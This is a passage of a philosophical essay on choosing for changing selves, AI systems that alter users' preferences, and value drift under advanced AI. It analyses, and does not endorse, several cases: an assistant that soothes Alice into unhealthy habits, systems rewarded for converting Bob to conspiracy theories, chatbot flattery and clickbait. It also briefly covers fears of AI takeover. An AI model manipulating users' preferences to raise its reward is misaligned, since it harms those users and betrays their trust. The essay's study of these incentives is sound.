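If we judge by the preferences Paul would have in each life, he is better off as a banker, but we neglect his interest in shaping what he will care about. If we judge by his present preferences, we keep assessing him as a banker by values he no longer holds. Voorhoeve thinks a weighted average has some of both faults. Suppose Paul has an artist's preferences for 30 years and then a banker's for 10, and each set counts in proportion to its duration. Evening classes that revived his taste for art could then improve his welfare while he was a banker, even if he saw no value in them.

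Voorhoeve wants a public standard of welfare and suggests a list of widely valued goods, such as health, leisure and the means to develop one's own values. Pettigrew is giving a theory of choice, so he can reply that a compromise will always disappoint someone. On Voorhoeve's numbers, the banker's life is worth 0.3*α* + (1 − *α*), which exceeds 0.8 only if *α*, the weight given to the artist's present self, is below about 0.29. Moderate concern for his present self is therefore enough to keep him painting. But this calculation uses extended preferences, while the selves in Pettigrew's formula rate only ways the world outside them might be, so Paul's wish to go on caring about art has no obvious place in the formula. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes the related complaint that preferences about what to prefer deserve more than the three pages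 Pettigrew gives them.

### How much each self should count

Pettigrew thinks that rationality places very few constraints on the weights beyond requiring them to add up to 1. He does not require people to weigh all their selves equally, because that could alienate them from their own decisions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post about the book, he says that the present self has something like a moral duty to its other selves, but may perhaps give its own values "a bit more weight". To justify the boat, the woman must give her present self a weight above 0.6, which is more than one and a half times the weight of her older self, and it is hard to say whether that is only a bit more.

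Philosophers disagree about whether past selves deserve any weight. Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do now partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit and James Griffin offered the counterexample of a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he should not call one, which seems to give his past values some authority. Pettigrew agrees that he should not, but thinks this is because the man still holds his atheist values and is merely tempted to act against them. A woman who had sincerely converted in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* could call a priest without this conflict.

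Pettigrew thinks gratitude is a better reason for giving weight to past selves. Roshni's late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her. Roshni knows her grandmother wanted her to go to university, and it seems reasonable for her to let that tip a close decision. He argues that people can owe something similar to their past selves. Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music, then lost interest and now wants to study physics. That work helped her win a university place, so she should give some weight to the values of the selves who did it.

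Pettigrew holds that only a genuine sacrifice obliges the person who benefits from it. Someone who does favours to get something in return has made an investment, which creates no such obligation. This protects people from moral blackmail, but it also excludes many of the past selves who seem to have the strongest claims. If Blandine practised because she wanted to be a musician, she was investing in that career. If she practised to give her later self a free choice, she made a sacrifice, but then choosing physics hardly betrays that earlier self. Likewise, if the woman at 70 saved for forty years specifically to go sailing, she made an investment and has no duty of gratitude to sail.

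For future selves, Pettigrew draws on Parfit's idea that people may care less about selves they are less closely connected to, for instance by memory and character. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that people who discount the future in this way can be exploited. Many memories fade within an hour, while others last for years, so the connection to later selves weakens quickly at first and then much more slowly, which makes preferences reverse.

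Suppose a man gives tomorrow's self half the weight of today's, and the self of the day after tomorrow 0.4 of that weight. On Monday he is due 3 blocks of chocolate on Tuesday, which are worth as much to him as 1.5 blocks now. He swaps them for 3.9 blocks on Wednesday, which are worth 1.56. On Tuesday, Wednesday's chocolate is worth only 1.95 to him, so he swaps it for 2.5 blocks at once. He ends up with half a block less than if he had refused both swaps.

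Pettigrew accepts that such people are typically exploitable but denies that this makes them irrational. He has to deny it, because his own theory permits similar reversals. If the woman always gives her present self a weight of 0.7, she should buy the boat at 30. At 70 her younger self has a weight of only 0.3, so the house is worth 4.8 and the boat 0.3, and if she could still change her mind she should sell the boat at a loss. One could again reply that what to do at 30 and at 70 are separate questions. That defence is weaker for the man with the chocolate, because each of his selves is supposed to act for the whole group of selves, and the group loses half a block whatever weights it uses.

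Pettigrew also gives more weight to selves whose values resemble the present self's. This keeps people from abandoning their values as soon as other values would be easier to satisfy. But weights matter only when selves rate the options differently, and this proposal gives a later self less weight the more it disagrees with the present one. For the woman, whose tastes will reverse, the result may be close to that of the present-preference rule.

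### Whether the weights contain the answer

Burri makes the main objection to the weights in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022). In one example, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money. Burri points out that the formula supports this conclusion only if Fernando gives his present self enough weight, which rationality does not require him to do.

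Pettigrew can appeal to Fernando's closer connection to his present self. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. If similarity to the present self determines the weights, she should commit her money to the portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable to give more weight to the later, morally better preference. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since he never claims his list of considerations is complete, but it allows the opposite view just as easily. Burri concludes that the book offers struggling decision-makers little more than useful pointers, though she doubts decision theory can do much better.

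Pettigrew's formula includes both the present-preference rule and the diagonal rule as special cases. It becomes the present-preference rule if the woman gives her self at 30 a weight of 1, and it gives the same judgment of her old age as the diagonal rule if she gives that self a weight of 0. She therefore cannot use the formula to decide which rule is right.

It does make the disagreement more precise. Two friends who give her opposite advice can check whether they disagree about what she will want at 70, how strongly she will want it, or how much her older self should count. If they agree on the ratings and the scale, they only need to decide whether 0.6 is too much weight for her present self.

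The woman still has to choose the weight herself, at 30. If she chooses whatever weight she now prefers, her older self has only as much influence as her present self cares to give it. The present-preference rule then governs the choice of weights instead of the choice of old age. Pettigrew can avoid this by insisting that she owes her later selves some weight whether or not she cares about them. But in the blog post he concedes that these duties do not determine exactly how much weight she owes, and her decision depends on whether that weight is more or less than 0.4.

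## Which preferences an AI should serve when it changes them

The woman is choosing a weight for herself, but a company that builds an AI assistant has to decide for its users which of their preferences the assistant will serve. The assistant may also change those preferences while serving them. Suppose engineers train a news app to keep its users satisfied for as long as possible. If they measure only satisfaction, the app gets the same score whether it satisfies users by finding articles that suit their tastes or by giving them tastes that are easier to suit.

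Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. The assistant learned in training that soothing Alice's worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them and supports her bad habits. She ends up truly satisfied, though at the start she would have been horrified to hear of this outcome. Whether the assistant has done what Alice wants depends on whether we judge by her earlier or later preferences, and its designers have to decide which to use before they train it.

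### A model with changing preferences

Engineers often describe such a system with a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over a series of steps. At each step *t*, the world is in a state *s*ₜ, the system takes an action *a*ₜ, and it receives a reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state. The goal of training is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. A single fixed reward function represents what the user wants.

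Carroll and colleagues replace the single function with a family of them. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the user
- *A*, the actions open to the AI
- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of each next state of the world and of the user, given the present ones and the AI's action
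- *R*(θ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), the reward that a user in cognitive state θ would assign to a step

The user's next cognitive state, θₜ₊₁, depends on the AI's action, *a*ₜ, so the AI can change what the user wants. A user in one cognitive state can also rate steps that she will live through in another, so any course of events in the model yields something like an attitude matrix, with cognitive states as rows and steps as columns.

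A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so it can change without any change in basic preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change of belief alone should count as a change in someone's reward function. But they note that existing methods of learning what people want from their behaviour and feedback do not reliably separate the two kinds of change.

If one policy is best by every reward function the user could come to have, the designer can simply choose it. Otherwise the model is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to pick an objective that says which reward functions judge which steps. For a series of *n* steps, three simple candidates are:

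- **Initial reward:** Σₜ *R*(θ₀; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), which judges every step by the preferences the user had at the start
- **Real-time reward:** Σₜ *R*(θₜ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), which judges each step by her preferences at that step
- **Final reward:** Σₜ *R*(θₙ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), which judges every step by the preferences she ends up with

### Bob and Diana

In the main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it exposed him and his ordinary self if it did nothing.

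| Bob's ratings | Do nothing | Expose him |
|---|---|---|
| As his ordinary self | 10 | −100 |
| As a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as his ordinary self. Over ten steps, the three objectives give these totals to a system that never exposes him and to one that always does.

| Objective | Never expose him | Always expose him |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 100 | −1,000 |
| Real-time reward | 100 | 800 |
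| Final reward | 100 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, the first exposure scores −100, because it is still judged by Bob's ordinary preferences, and the other nine score 100 each. Over *n* steps, constant exposure scores 100*n* − 200 and inaction scores 10*n*, so converting Bob scores higher if there are at least three steps. Under final reward, converting him scores higher even with one step, because only his preferences after the exposure count.

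Initial reward protects Bob here only because he doesn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he did, the same objective would favour exposing him to conspiracy theories forever and, if he recovered by chance, converting him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again from time to time what he wants might not help, since a converted Bob will say he wants more of the same.

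The second example uses the same numbers as the first. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge would energise her, and she would then rate nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. This time, an AI maximising initial reward would prevent a change that many people would welcome, while an AI maximising real-time or final reward would nudge her.

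Any objective that uses only the ratings and how actions change them must treat Bob and Diana alike. Someone who thinks the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana therefore needs information that the model leaves out. A designer has to work with whatever ratings the available methods produce, and Carroll and colleagues think these could easily be the same in both cases, even if accurate ratings would differ.

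The same argument applies to the philosophical rules, which also start from a table of ratings. Bykvist avoids it by assuming that all the attitudes in his matrix are equally informed and autonomous. That assumption may well exclude Bob's later attitudes, but then we make the important judgement about Bob before applying the rule. Pettigrew's weights are more flexible. If we average initial and final reward over the ten steps, with a weight of *α* on initial reward, constant influence scores 1,000 − 2,000*α* and inaction scores 100, so influence scores higher when *α* is below 0.45. A designer could set *α* at 0.9 for Bob and 0.2 for Diana, but only after deciding which of them ought to change.

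### The objectives and the rules they resemble

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table lists each objective, the philosophical rule it most resembles, and its effect if Bob starts as his ordinary self and Diana starts tired.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Nearest rule | Effect on Bob and Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Present-preference rule | Leaves them alone |
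| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Diagonal rule | Changes them |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Reasoning from future gladness | Changes them |
| Myopic reward | Those held at that step, ignoring all later steps | Present-preference rule, applied afresh each time | Leaves them alone |
| Natural shifts | Those they would hold at that step if the AI did nothing | Judging by one fixed set of "actual" preferences | Leaves them alone |
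| Constrained real-time | Those held at that step, with a ban on altering their natural course | Diagonal rule with an added restriction | Leaves them alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Counting informed desires | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set they could come to hold | Dominance | Leaves them alone |

Unlike the present-preference rule, initial reward never updates when preferences change. At 70, the woman could follow the present-preference rule and sell her boat, but an AI that served her initial preferences would still try to keep her at sea.

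It would not necessarily leave her preferences alone, either. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If an AI frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three, he drinks two, and his rating by his original preferences rises from −1 to 0. But now that he is anxious, he rates the same two units at −5. Carroll and colleagues also adapt Parfit's example of a poet, in which a man's greatest ambition is to write poetry but he would hate a poet's life once he had it. Initial reward favours pushing him into that life and keeping him there, though he will rate each later step at −10.

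Real-time reward leaves the poet alone, as the diagonal rule would. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. But a click is weak evidence that someone favours the life she is living. The diagonal rule also covers only which life is better for a person, so its defenders can deny that anyone may impose that life on her. But if Bob's ratings are genuine and share a common scale, the rule still implies that he would be better off as a conspiracy theorist, which is the same difficulty it had with Bricker's complacency pill.

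An example based on the cooking game Overcooked shows how both objectives can distort an ordinary collaboration. A player and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onion deliveries and one plate delivery, and the player comes to enjoy whichever task she does. At first she enjoys only delivering plates. A robot optimizing real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until she turns to onions, because she will then have three enjoyable deliveries per soup instead of one. A robot optimizing initial reward has an incentive to stop her from ever trying onions, even by her own choice, in case she starts to like them.

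Final reward resembles the reasoning of Harman's teenager, who expects to be glad that she had a child. The match is imperfect because she compares two options from a single later point of view, while under final reward the person each possible future produces judges that future. Final reward therefore compares the converted Bob's view of his conversion with the ordinary Bob's view of being left alone. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity between final reward and the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished responses. A response can influence the person about to rate it, for instance by flattering her or hiding information.

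Limiting how far ahead the system plans can remove the incentive to convert Bob. With only two steps, converting him earns 0 in real-time reward and inaction earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the AI can make one irreversible change to a person's preferences. If the average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average available without it by a fixed margin, real-time reward always favours the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

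But in the clickbait example, a system that ignores the future serves clickbait whenever the user is willing to click, because clickbait gets a click immediately and reduces her trust only later. A system with a longer horizon serves real news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because there is no future trust left to lose.

The remaining objectives limit the AI's influence in other ways. Natural shifts judges outcomes by people's preferences as they would have developed without the AI, so a teaching assistant gets no credit for an interest in music that its own lessons awakened. An AI with this objective would also still push the poet into his unhappy career, because his ambition would have lasted if the AI had done nothing. The constrained objective prevents this by forbidding the AI to change the natural course of people's preferences, but that rules out the music lessons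 too. Privileged reward has the same problem as the ideal preferences discussed earlier, since somebody has to say which preferences are ideal.

### Requiring every possible self to agree

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the most cautious attempt to permit some influence. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that a policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the user could come to have. The AI must choose an unambiguously desirable policy for which no other such policy scores higher under some of these reward functions and at least as high under the rest.

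Exposing Bob fails the test because his ordinary self objects, and nudging Diana fails for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues regard the test's conservatism as its main drawback, since in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. Doing nothing can also be hard to define. A social media feed, for example, has to show its users something, and whatever it shows may influence them.

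Unanimity also does not guarantee a good result for the person. In Bykvist's case against Dominance, a woman would prefer life 1 to life 2 whichever she led, although life 2 is the only one she would like while leading it. Suppose she will lead life 2 if the AI does nothing, but the AI can steer her into life 1. Steering her passes the unanimity test, but it moves her from a life she would have liked to one that leaves her indifferent.

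ParetoUD also permits frightening Charlie into drinking more, because even the anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one. Each comparison holds one set of preferences fixed, so the test seems to leave out the downside of becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues claim that their test harms no self "by construction", which is true in the sense that each self gets an outcome it prefers to inaction. But Charlie could reasonably complain that the AI made him more anxious.

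### Whether assistants change what people want

All these examples are invented, and they matter in practice only if conversations with real assistants can change people's preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day randomised trial run with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, depending on their assigned group. The analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

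| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Every group used ChatGPT daily, so familiarity with it probably does not explain the results. The groups started from different levels, but the differences in choosing an AI remained after adjusting for this. The evidence about choosing humans is weaker, because only the group with personal topics showed a significantly larger decline than the group with impersonal ones.

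In two laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather tell an AI or a human stranger about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The analysis covered 944 people. After a five-minute text chat, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect appeared whichever partner people had initially preferred.

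These preferences changed, but it is not clear that basic preferences did. After talking to an AI, participants also rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Someone who has always wanted a sympathetic listener and discovers that an AI can be one has learned about a means to something they already wanted, like the person who finds out what fluoride does. To isolate a change in basic preference, the researchers would have to show that people wanted human company less for its own sake, but they did not ask participants about this.

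One laboratory result is relevant to the incentive in the model. Among people who talked to an AI, those who had chosen to rated the conversation more highly than those who had wanted a human, although an automated assessment found the AI's replies equally empathic in both groups. If the initial preference caused the difference, a company could get better ratings without making its replies more empathic by first getting its users to prefer AI. But the researchers did not assign that preference at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their ratings.

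A questionnaire about general values comes closer to measuring basic preferences. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. After each of three dilemmas, participants read descriptions of people with various values and rated how well each one fitted them. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

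The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, on a scale derived from ratings between 1 and 6. These are small to medium effects, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from higher scores for values such as achievement and power. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the control group had fallen to between −0.06 and 0.08 points.

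The shift mostly disappeared by the next task, in a session that typically lasted 29 minutes, so it is hardly a new set of basic preferences. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active in a particular judgement from a person's more stable hierarchy of values. The conversations also took longer than reading the summary, so the extra time may explain part of the effect. But even a brief shift matters if someone makes a lasting choice during it. A person who accepts the job just after the chat may be acting on new priorities that will be gone by evening.

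The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to shift people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. These experiments support the premise that conversation can change preferences, at least for a while, but none tested how a system trained to maximise satisfaction affects its users. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and chatbot flattery as evidence that training already rewards undesirable influence. Both are consistent with that claim but have other possible explanations.

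### Judging how the change came about

Bob's and Diana's ratings give us no basis for treating them differently, so the missing information may be how each person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues refer to Nora Ammann's work on "legitimate value change". The idea is to ask whether the process that changed someone's preferences was acceptable, instead of whether the new preferences are better than the old ones. An AI might then be allowed to change what people want by teaching them or letting them try something new, but not by deceiving or coercing them.

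The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about outcomes can often agree about methods. A socialist and a conservative may both object to an AI that wins converts by lying, even converts to their own side. The proposal also avoids locking in a person's current values, which could still change as much as she liked by acceptable means.

However, banning lies would not be enough, because an AI can also influence someone by choosing which true things to mention and how long to dwell on them. The three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were not told to persuade anyone, yet people's priorities moved in the same direction with all three. It is hard to say whether this change was legitimate. The participants did their own reasoning, but they probably did not know that the conversation was affecting their priorities, and they had not agreed to that.

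If we require the person's consent, we have to choose when to ask, because Bob and Diana both refuse beforehand and approve afterwards. Asking only once lets the preferences held at that time decide, and requiring consent at both times blocks Diana's exercise along with Bob's conversion.

A better version is to ask people in advance which kinds of influence they want. On a good morning, Diana might say that she wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, even if she will resent it. Bob might say that he never wants an AI to draw him into conspiracy theories, however much he would enjoy them later. With their answers, the designer can distinguish the two cases without having to judge that exercise is better than conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions do not rate changes from one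 reward function to another. They suggest adding such ratings.

But wishes about influence can change too. An AI could first make Diana more tolerant of nudges and then rely on her tolerance. Alice's advance instruction to her assistant was a wish of this kind, and she may later withdraw it. The assistant should probably obey if she has reconsidered how she wants to live, but probably not if she withdraws it because the assistant has spent months soothing her worries. We cannot tell which happened from her wishes alone, so we need a standard of legitimacy that does not depend on what she now says.

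A fixed standard would stop the regress, but it would also favour some values over others. Suppose the standard permits any change that comes from weighing reasons for oneself. Someone who believes that faith should rest on obedience could regard an assistant that constantly invites her to weigh reasons as a corrupting influence. A designer can reply that every standard will disappoint somebody, and that a rule about methods leaves more open than a rule about which lives people should want. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes that the standard is not neutral. Carroll and colleagues find some reassurance in how people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves. For example, a friend who drags Diana out for a run usually knows her well enough to tell when she would mind.

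An agreed standard doesn't settle what to do after someone has broken it. Suppose an AI has deceived Bob into wanting conspiracy theories. If it keeps serving his new preferences, the deception succeeds, but secretly changing him back would be another manipulation. The AI could tell him what happened and let him decide. That may work if his new outlook depends on the false claims. But if he has also come to value the excitement and company for their own sake, he may still want more conspiracy theories after learning the truth.

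## Whether a change in human values under advanced AI is a loss

Bob is one person, so the AI can at least tell him the truth and ask what he wants now. If advanced AI changes a whole society's values over several generations, the people who would have objected may be dead before anyone can ask them, and the people who approve may exist only because of the change. Value drift, which means any change in a society's basic preferences beyond the learning of new facts, has happened on this scale many times without AI. Such a change may be a loss, an improvement or neither.

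### How AI could change what a society values

AI systems could shape people directly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes a world in which people's beliefs depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to most. The chatbot experiments with individual users lasted a month at most, so we can learn little from them about people who grow up with an AI tutor.

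AI could also change values without persuading anyone, by changing which ways of life succeed. The same survey argues that people who lose their economic leverage also lose political and social influence. If companies no longer needed human workers, employers would stop rewarding diligence, schools might stop teaching it, and within two generations few people might admire it. Nobody would have to change their mind, because each generation would adapt to the conditions it grew up in.

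In a third case, AI systems' own values shape events. People might keep exactly the values they have today but have almost no influence on what happens. Some writers still treat this as one more change of values between generations, because they regard AI systems as humanity's successors. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's claim that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants".

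AI might also stop values from changing. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, mentions that autonomous systems could push human values in an undesirable direction or reinforce outdated ones. But calling a direction undesirable or a value outdated requires a standard for judging the change.

Research can easily assume a standard for judging whether a change in values is a loss. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI assistants can produce value lock-in, where a society's values become hard to change. The model measures success on the assumption that the environment sets the right direction of change, and the paper acknowledges that the model does not distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift. The model also leaves out generational turnover, so it is a reasonable approximation only within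 a generation.

### Later people are not later selves

The rules for the woman choosing between the boat and the house do not carry over directly to a society, because she will still be the same person at 70, while the citizens of a later century will be other people. Prudence therefore gives present people no reason to care how those citizens fare, and any reason they have must be moral. The woman can defend neglecting her future by saying that it is hers to neglect, but present people cannot use that defense for neglecting the future of later citizens.

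Because of this difference, later people also have less authority over earlier people's wishes. If the woman gives up her love of sailing, she can release others from promises they made to her about it, but a citizen born in 2300 cannot release anyone from a promise made to us, because we never authorised her to speak for us.

Which people exist may also depend on the path a society takes. Parfit pointed out that if a couple had conceived at a different time, they would have had a different child. A policy that affects where people work and whom they meet will produce an entirely different population after a few generations. The people living under changed values could not then complain that they would have been better off under the old ones, since they would never have existed if the old values had lasted.

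This creates a difficulty for the diagonal rule. Bykvist uses it to compare two lives that one person could lead, but here nobody lives in both futures, so neither future is better *for* any of the later people. Comparing them requires another moral principle. Parfit suggested that if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, it would be worse if the people who lived were worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle lets us compare two such populations by how well their members' lives go, but it concerns the value of outcomes rather than anyone's personal good.

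The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the moral importance of the distinction with an example. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create someone who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it towards a different button, which will create someone who loves joy and beauty and would be glad to exist. Diverting the boulder is very different from breaking into the paperclip-lover's house and altering her brain while she sleeps, which overrides the wishes of an existing person. Carlsmith, following Parfit, thinks our influence on later generations is almost always like diverting the boulder, though he doubts that the distinction alone will yield a coherent ethics.

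Rapid change would make the two kinds harder to separate. Hanson expects rates of technological and economic change to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, with culture roughly keeping pace. At fifty times the present rate, the forty years between the woman's choice and her old age would bring as much cultural change as 2,000 years would now. Many of the people who had to live under the new values would then already hold the old ones.

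### Two possible futures

Suppose a country can choose how far to let AI into its homes and schools. In one future, parents raise their own children, and people value close families much as they do now. In the other, AI tutors raise children in large groups, and adults care less about family and more about festivals, exploration and the art they make together. Both futures have the same number of people, equally free and well informed. The ratings below are averages on a common scale, which is again a large assumption.

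| Who is judging | Preserved values | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Present people | +10 | +3 |
| The people living in that future | +9 | +12 |

Under the present-preference rule, preservation is better by 10 − 3 = 7 points. Under the diagonal rule, extended to populations by Parfit's principle, change is better by 12 − 9 = 3 points. Present people rate the changed future above zero, so they can call the change a loss, meaning that they prefer the alternative, while admitting that the result would be good.

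We could count both sets of ratings, giving the inhabitants' ratings full weight and present people's ratings a weight of *w*. The preserved future then scores 9 + 10*w* and the changed one 12 + 3*w*. The preserved future scores higher only if *w* is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Weight of present people | Preserved values | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 12.9 |
| 3/7 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
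| 0.6 | 15 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 19 | 15 |

If each person's rating counted once, the result would depend on how many people there were. Every present person contributes 7 points in favour of preservation and every later person contributes 3 in favour of change, so preservation wins only if there are fewer than about 2.3 times as many later people as present people. Over many generations, later people would almost certainly exceed that number, so present people would hardly ever win. But counting this way would also favour a government that filled the future with people who were very easy to please. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who populates the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, but their high ratings would not make his plan acceptable.

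So far the example assumes that all 7 points come from unconditional wishes. Suppose instead that 5 of them come from wishes that are conditional on later people sharing them. Present people might want families to gather for certain holidays, but only if those families still care about the holidays. These wishes are satisfied in the preserved future and cancelled in the changed one. If a cancelled wish counts the same as a satisfied one, the 5 points drop out of the comparison. The changed future then comes out ahead by 3 − 2 = 1 point, even if present people have full weight.

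If satisfied desires instead score their full strength and cancelled ones score zero, the 5 points remain and preservation still wins by 7 − 3 = 4 points at full weight. Preservation would win at full weight on either scoring if more than 3 of the 7 points came from ideals, such as present people's wish that parents love their children whether or not later people care about it.

If the inhabitants of the changed future were AI systems, we would first have to ask whether they have a welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly. Suppose they rate their future at +12, but this rating counts only if they have a welfare. The diagonal rule then favours the changed future only if the chance that they have a welfare is above 9/12, or 75 per cent. Hanson disagrees sharply on this question with people who expect AI to destroy everything of value.

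### Hanson on unaligned descendants

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson argues that we should never have expected our descendants to share our values. Anthropologists have found that humans are culturally very plastic. Over the past 100,000 years, cultural change has roughly kept pace with technological and economic change, and all three will probably become much faster. If so, people will soon have very different values whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that people readily treat AIs as alien partly because they are prejudiced against minds made of metal and partly because they fear change.

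He returned to the argument on the day that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Knowing how natural selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances.
2. We therefore can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us.
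3. Most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us.
4. Minds that feel joy or embody anything of value are rare, so these AIs will probably embody little value.

Hanson objects that this reasoning applies to any descendants who change through selection or training. He thinks it proves too much, because we could use it to divide future creatures into a small "us" and a large "them" and conclude that they will kill us and that no one on either side will be happy. He doubts that joy is rare and that past training predicts nothing. He also doubts that we can influence AIs only at the start, since people might spend a long time observing how AIs behave and rewarding the behaviour they prefer.

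This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every change in values destroys all value. It is less effective against the fear of being killed. Present people would suffer that loss whatever values their killers held, and they can object to it without claiming that their killers' descendants will live worthless lives.

Someone who fears AI can accept Hanson's comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. If extreme value drift caused by AI would be a loss, then perhaps equally extreme drift among humans would be too. Hanson has shown that we should treat the two cases alike unless we can find a relevant difference, but he has not shown that neither would be a loss.

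Speed is one proposed difference. Hanson replies that cultural change should also be fast, and that he does not see why clock time should matter rather than the rate at which the creatures involved experience events. But clock time matters to slower creatures who live through the change. A parent whose children live by values she cannot understand has a complaint that someone who died centuries earlier does not. Hanson admits that older minds could not count on a peaceful retirement if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

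Another proposed difference is that human values can change only so far. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz presents an exchange in which Katja Grace suggests that people's instrumental values have changed a great deal, while a core, such as experiencing happiness, has changed much less. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. If Grace is right, many historical changes resemble the fluoride case, in which only beliefs about means changed, so they are weak precedents for a change in basic preferences. The exchange does not settle this, because the same historical evidence fits either view. For example, a warrior who sought glory may have wanted it for its own sake or because he expected it to make him happy.

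Hanson does have a standard of his own. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, he asks which of the influences that produced our values we should embrace and which we should reject as random errors. At the extremes, we could embrace every accident that shaped us, or we could see ourselves as products of natural selection and make continued success at it our core aim. He finds no principled position between these extremes and leans towards the second.

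On that standard, a change in values would be a loss only if it made our descendants less likely to last and spread. None of the four ratings in the example would matter in itself. A comment under the post shows how strange this standard is. If our descendants evolved into mouse-like rodents with no higher intelligence, and friendly aliens carried them around the galaxy for millions of years, they would count as a success by the standard of natural selection. Most people would still prefer a much smaller number of intelligent descendants confined to Earth. Natural selection explains why we have many of our preferences, but that does not mean we should make reproductive success our aim.

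### Carlsmith on fragile values

Carlsmith thinks Hanson has found a real problem, though he rejects parts of the critique. Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* examines Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. Yudkowsky argues that a future lacking just one component of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, might consist of a single excellent experience repeated forever, and he considers such a future worthless.

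The general reasoning relies on an effect called extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary choices because those choices come from a narrow range. But if a very powerful agent searches every possible arrangement of the world for the one that ranks highest by its own values, the result may rank very low by the other set.

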